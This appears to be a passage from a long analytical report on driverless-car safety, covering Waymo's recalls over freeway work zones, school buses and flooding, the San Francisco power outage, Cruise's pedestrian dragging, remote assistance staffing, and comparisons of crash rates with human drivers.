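Track tests check the sensors, the software and the car's motion, but the dummy at GoMentum moved as instructed and the vehicles around Feng's Lincoln were virtual. To check whether simulated people behave realistically, a developer has to compare them with real people on public roads. Crashes are too rare for this, but a developer could use the simulation to predict how often its cars will brake hard or other vehicles will cut in close to them, and then compare the prediction with what happens over the next few million miles.

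Waymo has the data for such a comparison, but its announcements of SimulationCity and the Waymo World Model don't include one.

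## Failures on real roads

Recall reports are some of the best public evidence of what goes wrong after a driverless car has passed its developer's tests. When a company finds a safety defect, it must write and file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, even if the remedy is only a software update. Waymo's recent reports describe each fault and its correction but not the simulations that Waymo ran before releasing the software, so they don't show whether Waymo had ever simulated the situation involved.

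### Freeway work zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company came to offer them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Freeways are simpler than city streets in some ways, since they have no crossings or oncoming traffic. A work zone removes much of that simplicity, because workers may be standing in a lane that the car's map shows as open.

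The first known failures were in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and entered work zones that road authorities had scheduled. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into active construction. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the work zone or given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, but did not say how many cars each cause affected. In the second case, a car could have detected the cones correctly and still driven between them.

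In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Elliot Slade describes riding in a Waymo along Highway 101. He said the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", and police followed it.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day. In a statement to Quartz (2026), it said it had found "an area of improvement". On 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 cars capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. By 29 June all of them had new software meant to recognise freeway work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help a car that enters one.

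According to the recall report, the return to freeways began on 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Popa put it in late July. The earlier date may refer to the first drives and the later one to public rides.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another had trouble with a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which patrol cars hold back every lane while somebody clears debris. Potter describes the incident in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, officers closed the gap, and the car went back to its lane. Traffic breaks don't need cones or closure signs, so drivers have to infer from the patrol cars' movements that they should stay behind them.

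California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, for both testing and rides. The DMV had revised its rules in April to add oversight and enforcement. *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (California State Assembly, 2026) calls this the most significant update since 2018. The order became public on 17 November, when *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the DMV had found an "imminent hazard". The DMV objected mainly that the incursions had continued after Waymo's corrections.

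Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It said the US 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter also quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents", and reports that it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Before lifting the order, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV gave no timetable, and the order was apparently still in force in early December.

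The failure therefore returned after two rounds of correction. The corrections may still have helped. The April changes mainly concerned planned closures, and the cars that failed in May drove between cones. After the June update, Waymo went three to four and a half months before the next publicly known incursion. But the number of closures its cars handled correctly in that time isn't public, so nobody outside the company can tell how far the failure rate fell.

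### Why work zones are difficult

ROADWork4D is Ghosh and colleagues' collection of road scenes rebuilt from dashcam footage. They chose work zones because these combine rare objects, unusual layouts and unusual human behavior. The objects include arrow boards, barrels and temporary signs, one of which read "Burger King Closed During Construction". Cones may send traffic across a double yellow line or into a lane that the map assigns to oncoming cars. Workers shovel in live traffic, and flaggers control it with paddles or gestures. National rules set minimum standards for work zones, but states and cities add their own rules.

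The researchers removed all moving road users from the scenes and ran the planners again to find out how much of the difficulty came from layout. Scores are out of 100.

| Planner | With traffic | Without traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pluto, a neural network with a rule-based safety check | 57.5 | 62.2 |
| PDM-Closed | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Pluto, neural network only | 32.7 | 31.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 24.0 | 32.2 |
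| PlanTF, another neural network | 17.7 | 18.3 |

Most of the scores hardly changed, so an empty work zone was nearly as hard for these planners as a busy one. The simulator gave them the exact position of every object, so perception errors can't explain this. A better explanation is that several of them tend to follow the centre line of a mapped lane, which works almost everywhere else. The best planner left the mapped road in only 1.2% of scenes, but it left the lanes that the human driver had used in 17.8%, and it was sometimes in a lane that cones had closed.

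The experiment probably understates how much people's behaviour matters, because the simulated traffic followed the IDM, the old car-following formula, which can't represent a flagger or a police traffic break. The planners were also academic, and Ghosh and colleagues say it is an open question whether their scores predict performance on real roads. The result is consistent with Waymo's failures but doesn't explain them.

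More varied training data helped somewhat. At first, PlanTF drove very cautiously and made little progress through the scenes. Training on work zones from a single city improved its score across all 17 cities, and training on ten cities gave most of the improvement that training on all 17 did. Even then, it only matched Diffusion Planner, which had no extra training on these work zones and still handled them poorly.

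### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and wait while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for such buses but then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to two individually reasonable features. Waymo's software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no trouble of this kind until Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, in a release dated 20 August and deployed widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and set the car moving to clear the road.

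In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Corrected software reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

The school district in Austin, Texas, reported more illegal passes after the update, so Waymo had not fully solved the problem with school buses. These passes could have had a different cause, since the recall concerned only one way of failing to wait.

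Strigini warns about this kind of side effect. Even a long record of waiting correctly for school buses before August would have been weak evidence of how the new release would behave.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit reached flood water that it could not safely cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow down for such water on faster roads instead of stopping.

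Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. When it filed the report on 6 May, it was still working on a permanent remedy. The interim fix covered 3,791 cars and made the operational design domain smaller, but it did not make the cars any better at driving near floods. If no Waymo car enters deep water for a year, that may only mean that Waymo has become good at keeping its cars away from roads that might flood.

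The case is also relevant to the generated flood that Waymo had presented in February. The car detected the water but made the wrong decision. A developer can test for this kind of error without realistic images, by giving the planner data that indicates deep water ahead and checking whether it stops the car. It is unclear from the recall report whether Waymo had run such a test.

### The San Francisco power outage

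A fire at an electricity substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to a large part of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in the road, which made the traffic jams worse. Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* puts this down to cars that did not know how to drive without working signals. Waymo's own explanation, published that week, was more complicated. It said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many asked at once that the answers came late.

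If Waymo is right, each junction was a fairly ordinary problem, but the number of them was unusual. A simulation of one car at one dark junction could have gone perfectly without showing that the queue would form. Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively. That change is hard to judge without another outage of similar size.

### Cruise's pedestrian dragging

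The most serious of these cases happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise said in its recall report that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and so tried to pull the car out of the lane. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after such a collision. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said that Cruise had not at first shown it the video of the dragging, and Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that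 it had submitted a false report.

Cruise never resumed its driverless service, so the correction was never tested there. A better response to the crash might have kept Cruise in business longer, since the regulator's objections were about the company's honesty as well as its software.

### One cause, many cars

Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately. Suppose 100 of them pass a badly marked closure, and each has a 1% chance of driving into it. On average one will, and the chance that seven or more do is less than one in 10,000. Now suppose 100 cars run the same software, which has a 1% chance of misreading that closure. The average is still one, but usually no car drives in, and occasionally all 100 do.

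Real fleets fall between these extremes, because each car arrives at a slightly different moment and has different traffic around it. Waymo's known incursions into freeway work zones still look very clustered. At least 16 cars entered them on only four days, with one, five, seven and three cars on the respective days.

In an early example from December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted the pickup's path both times. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists a recall over towed vehicles among Waymo's earlier recalls and counts the work zone recall as the sixth.

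Clustering also makes the measured failure rate less certain than it looks. If the 16 incursions were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 0.6 and 1.6 times the measured one (95% interval). If they amount to four independent events, the range widens to between 0.3 and 2.6 times. A fleet of identical cars could also drive for months without a failure and then have seven in a day, so a short clean record is less reassuring for the fleet than for the same number of human drivers.

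The outage was a different sort of correlated failure. The power cut created the same difficulty for hundreds of cars that all relied on the same staff, so they could fail together even if the software in each car had no fault.

Shared software also has a large advantage, because a correction reaches every car. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, whereas a person who learns to wait for school buses doesn't pass that lesson on to other drivers. But a regulator that loses confidence in the software has reason to stop every car that runs it. Three Waymo cars entered the closure on US 101, and within two weeks the company had no freeway service anywhere.

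### Rare, unfamiliar or poorly tested

Only some of these failures involved rare situations. Few drivers will ever have a pedestrian thrown under their car by someone else, and a power cut across much of a large city is unusual, but school buses stop on American streets every school day.

Work zones are also common. Ghosh and colleagues chose them partly because they are so frequent in routine driving, and cite 898 deaths in American work zones in 2023, so human drivers find them dangerous too. Any particular arrangement of cones, signs, machinery and workers is rare. A company that waits to meet each arrangement will face the full long-tail problem, but a person who has driven through 50 work zones can usually manage the next one. When software can't, the problem is poor generalisation more than rarity. Waymo's incursions returned after two corrections, which is fairly good evidence for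 this, although each correction may have improved how the software handled many closures that nobody heard about.

Weak testing is harder to establish from outside the company. It is most plausible for the school bus fault, because the cars got worse at handling an ordinary situation with a software release, and Waymo found the cause only after they were on the road. Waymo may well have tested school buses before that release, but the fault appeared only when the car also decided that it was blocking somebody, so a small set of bus scenarios might never have triggered it.

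In several of the failures, the car noticed at least part of what was happening but followed a rule that works nearly everywhere, such as clearing the way for a bus, leaving the lane after a collision, or avoiding some other freeway hazard, when a different rule should have taken priority. Software with 50 such rules has 1,225 pairs, few enough for engineers to go through them all and stage conflicts in simulation. Each pair can conflict in many ways, so this would not catch everything, but it is much more manageable than searching through every scene a road might produce.

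## How driverless services handle situations they cannot resolve

Driverless services opened long before their developers had worked through all such conflicts. This was possible because a car that can't resolve a situation may still be safe if it avoids the situation, stops in time, or gets help. Suppose a car meets something it can't handle every 50 miles, and its software detects the problem in all but one of 10,000 cases. On average, the car drives 500,000 miles between undetected problems. In the other 9,999 cases, the passengers are only delayed, as long as the stop or the help is safe.

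### Restricting roads and areas

The simplest measure is to limit the cars' operational design domain so that they stay off roads they can't handle. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company's cars may drive in an area. The Public Utilities Commission then reviews the company's passenger safety plan and decides whether it may sell driverless rides there. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the dates for Waymo.

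| Area | DMV approval | Commission approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

These dates partly reflect time spent on paperwork. Waymo took two months to apply for the last expansion, and the commission's staff then asked for more detail about children riding alone and about major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. The staff rejected the objection because road safety is the DMV's responsibility.

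Waymo also sets its own limits. Before the November pause, its cars used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, Aguilar Prieto reports. It begins expansions with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

Limiting where the cars can drive slows trips and loses business, and no boundary excludes every hard situation. On 20 November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars again, over closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Police direct traffic on ordinary streets too, so a taxi service can't avoid such junctions by staying off freeways. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan also asks what happens if a police diversion sends a car onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use.

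### Maps, sensors and a check on every path

In August 2026 Waymo published ten lessons from its driverless miles. In the first two, it defends its use of several kinds of sensor and of detailed maps. The software treats the map as one more input, a stored record of the road that helps when visibility is poor. Waymo has partly automated the work of making the map and keeping it current. The map is least reliable where the road has just changed, as in a work zone, so the software must be able to override it.

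Using several kinds of sensor gives the car more than one chance to detect something. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. Heavy rain can impair both at once, so the real benefit is smaller, which is one reason to carry radar too.

Waymo says its record shows that cameras alone are not enough for driverless service at scale. But its cars also had other sensors, so the record can't settle whether cameras alone would be enough. Karpathy, who used to work at Tesla, told Patel that Waymo's many sensors gave it an early start, but that Tesla's approach is more scalable. Extra sensors make each car more expensive, and they don't correct bad decisions. In April's flood case, for example, the car detected the water but kept driving.

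Waymo guards against bad decisions with an independent layer, itself an AI system, that checks every proposed path. The checker helps only to the extent that it and the main software make different mistakes, and because it is also learned, it could misread a line of cones just as the main software did. A strict checker will also stop the car unnecessarily. Waymo doesn't say how often the checker intervenes or how often it is wrong.

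Waymo adds a vision-language model to help with unusual scenes. This kind of model interprets images and text together and is trained on much more than driving. Waymo trained it with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. The vision-language model gives hints about what a scene means, but it is weak at judging space and too slow to control the car. A car at 30 mph travels 13 metres every second, so faster software has to do the driving.

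Waymo gives a police officer using hand signals at a collision as its example of a scene where the model helps. The recall over junctions where people direct traffic by hand came three months later. The fault may be in another part of the software, but the model evidently didn't make the cars reliable in that kind of situation.

### One blocked street

When the software is still uncertain, it can request remote assistance from a person. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car on a narrow, blocked street that has to make way for a truck. A private driveway has room for the car, but the software normally avoids driveways.

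The car sends a request for help and keeps looking for a way through. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before a person answers. If the software doesn't, the request goes to an available worker whom Waymo has certified for that kind of problem. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the street became blocked.

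Often the worker only has to answer a question, such as which lane a row of cones is meant to close. They can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. In this case, the worker proposes a path that uses the driveway.

In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo describes what seems to be the same case. The software waited to take the path because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the way was clear, the car backed up to make room, the worker proposed a path back onto the road, and the car followed it. If the car had remained stuck, Waymo could have sent someone to drive it away.

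When a car asks for advice, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The signal takes about 0.15 seconds each way to Waymo's American centres and 0.25 seconds to those in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats such delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research concerns steering from a distance. A round trip of half a second matters much less when a car is stationary and waiting for advice, provided that the software checks whether the scene has changed in the meantime, for example because a cyclist has arrived.

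### How much help the cars get

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was then giving 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants could have spent an average of at most 106 seconds per ride.

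The cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or 200,000 hours at an assumed average of 20 mph. Staff could have been helping for at most 6% of those hours. The true share is probably much lower, because some staff must be free for sudden demand and the 70 staff include the team that deals with collisions and the police.

Nobody outside these companies knows how often remote staff help their vehicles. Senator Markey's office asked seven of them, and all seven refused to say. Waymo told the senator that requests per mile had fallen substantially, but called the figures a trade secret. It also argued that the total number of requests is a poor measure of performance because the software resolves most of them itself. If so, the company has good reason to publish the number of requests that people answered instead.

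Cruise was more open in 2023. Gizmodo reported that its cars opened a session every four to five miles and received help during 2% to 4% of driving time, with one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Cruise said its cars often opened a session before it was certain that they would need help. These figures are old, and Waymo's rate may be very different, but Waymo's staffing would allow help that frequent. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could give one for every 2.8 miles driven.

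Karpathy had this kind of help in mind when he told Patel in October 2025 that companies had not really removed the person from the car but had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He also said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system, and when he guessed that its cars avoid parts of a city with a poor signal, he admitted he was making it up.

Waymo says its remote staff don't watch the cars continuously, can't steer them, and give advice that the software may reject. The nearest thing to an exception is a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which Waymo had never used outside training when it wrote to Markey. Tesla's staff have more control and can, as a last resort, drive a stuck taxi at up to 10 mph.

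The staffing figures mostly support Waymo. On the 20 mph assumption, an average of about 1,200 of its cars were moving at once, too many for 70 people to drive. But Karpathy is right that people still make some of the hardest judgements out of passengers' sight. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) goes further and says that all robotaxis have remote drivers. Koopman thinks the real question is whether the car and its remote helper are acceptably safe together. This is a more useful question than who counts as a driver, because bad advice can cause harm whether or not the helper counts as one.

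### Wrong answers, late answers and safe stops

Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The software is supposed to reject unsafe advice. It can do this fairly well when the danger is a cyclist in the proposed path, but it is much less likely to catch an error about the specific thing it requested help with.

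An outside audit commissioned by Waymo found that its remote assistance programme followed the industry's recommended practice (Waymo, 2025). The audit covered training and procedures, so it doesn't show how often the assistants' advice is wrong.

Answers can also come too late. Waymo (2026) told the state's regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area during the San Francisco power outage and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary congestion caused some of these stops. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve them in the remaining cases.

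The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted at least 63 retrievals. It also reported that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to be the number of stops, not the number of cars.

A staff large enough for normal days can quickly fall behind when requests surge. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 140 requests a minute. If 829 cars sent requests at once, the last would wait about six minutes, even if no cars in other cities needed help. In San Francisco, requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended rides 55 minutes later.

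Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights.

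If no answer comes, the car should stop somewhere safe. Aurora (2026) says its driverless trucks would, for example, pull off the freeway. Waymo's cars should pull over if they lose their connection. But a safe place isn't always available, and a stopped car can block others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis in the San Francisco outage were blocking other robotaxis. Staff who deal with each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

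Other people may also need the car moved before remote staff can arrange it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer in Austin had to get into a stopped Waymo and drive it out of the way.

Stops and remote help also depend on the software detecting that something is wrong. The passenger on Highway 101 said his car sped up after passing the cones, which suggests the software had not recognised the closure as a reason to stop.

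### From a road event to new software

Developers can use difficult events to improve the software so that cars need less help in future. A passenger, a local resident or Waymo's automated Critic may flag an event. Waymo's tools then extract the recording and label it by type. Engineers retrain the models on such cases, and the new version goes through simulation and a safety review before release.

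For the blocked street, engineers might label the case as one where a truck leaves no room to pass but a driveway is free. They could vary the size of the truck and the timing of the cyclist, then check that the retrained software uses the driveway when it needs to. They would also have to check that it hadn't started taking shortcuts across driveways elsewhere.

The school bus correction took eight weeks from the first known case to the last updated car. The cycle depends on how events are selected. If a car does something dangerous that the Critic classifies as normal and nobody complains, there may be no case to label. Records of remote assistance can help with selection, because each request marks a moment when the software had low confidence. Aurora records its remote sessions and reviews them to improve its product.

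### What driverless miles add to simulation

In its other lessons, Waymo favours fewer and larger models, an independent critic, closed-loop simulation, formal safety governance and continual retraining. All ten lessons are the company's own conclusions, and it publishes little evidence with them. Its claim that simulation finds some of the rarest events before cars meet them on the road seems to conflict with its claim that there is "no substitute" for driverless miles.

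Simulation is good at producing variations on events that engineers or their models can already represent, while Waymo argues that driverless operation reveals situations that simulations or human supervisors might "unconsciously smooth over". The San Francisco outage is a good example, although Waymo doesn't use it as one. If each car had carried a test driver, the driver would have taken it through the dark junction, and the queue for remote answers would never have formed. A simulator could have produced the queue, but only if engineers had thought to include the remote staff as well as the cars.

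Waymo has not published how many serious faults it found first in simulation, in supervised driving and in driverless service, which it would need to do to show how much each contributes. Its history suggests that simulation alone was not enough. Even after billions of simulated miles, it first opened driverless rides only in the suburbs of Phoenix, then expanded area by area. Markey's office found that every operator it examined still relies on remote workers. Existing services therefore came from combining simulation with restricted areas, experience on real roads and human help, and no company has shown that it could run one on simulation alone.

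## Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates. The company's own figures, insurance claims and an independent study all support this, although their estimates of the gap differ. These sources are much weaker evidence about deaths, other companies' cars and unusual situations.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

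Waymo regularly updates a public comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026 it covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts the crashes in the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. It then estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

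| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The interval for serious crashes is wide because there were only three. A fleet that averaged anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three. Even the smallest reduction in the interval, 85%, would be very good.

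The improvement is largest where human drivers make the most harmful mistakes. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, against an expected 93. It had only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than expected (88 against 169), and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Most of them are probably other drivers hitting Waymo's cars, which Waymo's software can do little to prevent.

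The method behind these figures has passed peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied it to 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than with human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer airbag crashes there (76% to 98%). Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types they examined. The reduction in injury crashes at junctions was still 96% after Waymo had driven nearly five times as far.

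### What goes into a human benchmark

A human crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, and either number can be misleading. To calculate the rate, Waymo uses police records and official traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars.

The fair human benchmark for a driverless fleet is the rate of crashed vehicles, not the rate of crashes. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. When a driverless car and a human-driven car collide, the fleet's record gains one crashed vehicle, so its rate is comparable to the 3.3 figure. Comparing it with 1.9 would make the fleet's crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

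Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, since police records don't count untouched vehicles either. If a driver swerves around a hesitating Waymo and hits a lamp post, the crash does not appear in Waymo's figures.

People also fail to report many crashes, while driverless companies have had to report even trivial contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. It also raises the human injury-crash rate by assuming that 32% of these crashes are not reported to the police, a national estimate that may be wrong for particular cities. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of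 82% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting the human crash rate in each small area by how much its own cars drive there. Quartz (2026) described the comparison as one with people "traveling identical routes", which overstates how closely the routes match. The human mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although driving late at night is riskier. Because none of these cities gets much snow, the results don't apply to snowy roads.

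Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles, about four times the rate in Phoenix. The Bay Area therefore accounts for more than half of the 58 expected serious crashes but only 30% of the miles. If the true human rate in San Francisco were half as high, Waymo's overall advantage in serious crashes would still be 93%, down from 95%.

### Newer cars and fault

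Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, and newer cars tend to have better safety features. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, checked this by comparing liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, restates the results.

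| Compared with | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

Newer vehicles therefore explain very little of the difference. Liability claims also partly account for fault, since they concern damage for which somebody holds the driver or operator responsible. However, the claims data cover less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

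### An independent study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. To account for unreported human crashes, the researchers removed trivial crashes from the driverless cars' total, rather than adding the missing crashes to the human total as Waymo did. They read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies' cars, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

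Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles by then and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same regions. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly the figure from Waymo's own method.

Teoh and colleagues think they probably counted too many of the driverless cars' crashes, because NHTSA's records list police involvement in only 68% of those they judged clearly reportable. But the records also list it in 16% of the much larger group they judged too minor. Together, these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, compared with the 159 crashes they counted. Raising Waymo's total in proportion would reduce its advantage from 68% to about 64%, so the choice of which crashes to count makes little difference.

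The results for individual cities vary more. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is very uncertain because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

The disagreement is more serious for San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues' figures show a 76% reduction in injury crashes, compared with 90% in Waymo's newer data. Teoh and colleagues use human drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the places where its cars drive. The resulting rates for human drivers are 1.27 and 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, respectively, and Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that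 gap. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer because its cars mostly stayed in the city itself in those years, but it also depends much more on modelling.

Teoh and colleagues also judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes and might have been the main contributor to another five. The car was standing still in 28 of the 64.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that empty cars can artificially lower the injury rate, since there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty, and 81% of those were in crashes that damaged only property, compared with 55% of the occupied cars. But a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and in the newer data crashes that set off airbags fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of the improvement.

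### How many deaths to expect

The United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). At that rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. However, the national rate is not closely comparable to Waymo's record because it includes freeways and rural roads. It also counts people killed, while the rest of Waymo's comparison counts vehicles in crashes.

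Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. On urban roads other than freeways, in the regions where Waymo operated, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles. Over Waymo's distance, that gives

$$\frac{4{,}895}{222\ \text{billion}}\times 271.3\ \text{million}\approx 6.0$$

For the 300 million miles that Waymo had passed by late October, the expected number is 6.6.

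Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its count of three serious crashes by the end of June includes any fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. A few more are possible, since Waymo leaves out any crash for which it can't get the police report.

| Fatal crashes among the three | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% interval |
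|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 62% |
| 1 | 17% | 0% to 93% |
| 2 | 33% | 4% to 121% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% to 147% |

No fatal crashes, or only one, would be fairly good evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in deaths less often than human drivers are. If there were two or three, the cars could still be no better than human drivers, or somewhat worse.

The expected number is also uncertain and may well be too high. About 20% of the human crashes in the study happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, where crashes are more likely to be fatal, but none of Waymo's did. If the right number were three instead of six, even a record with no fatal crashes would only just reach the zero-failure rule's 95% confidence.

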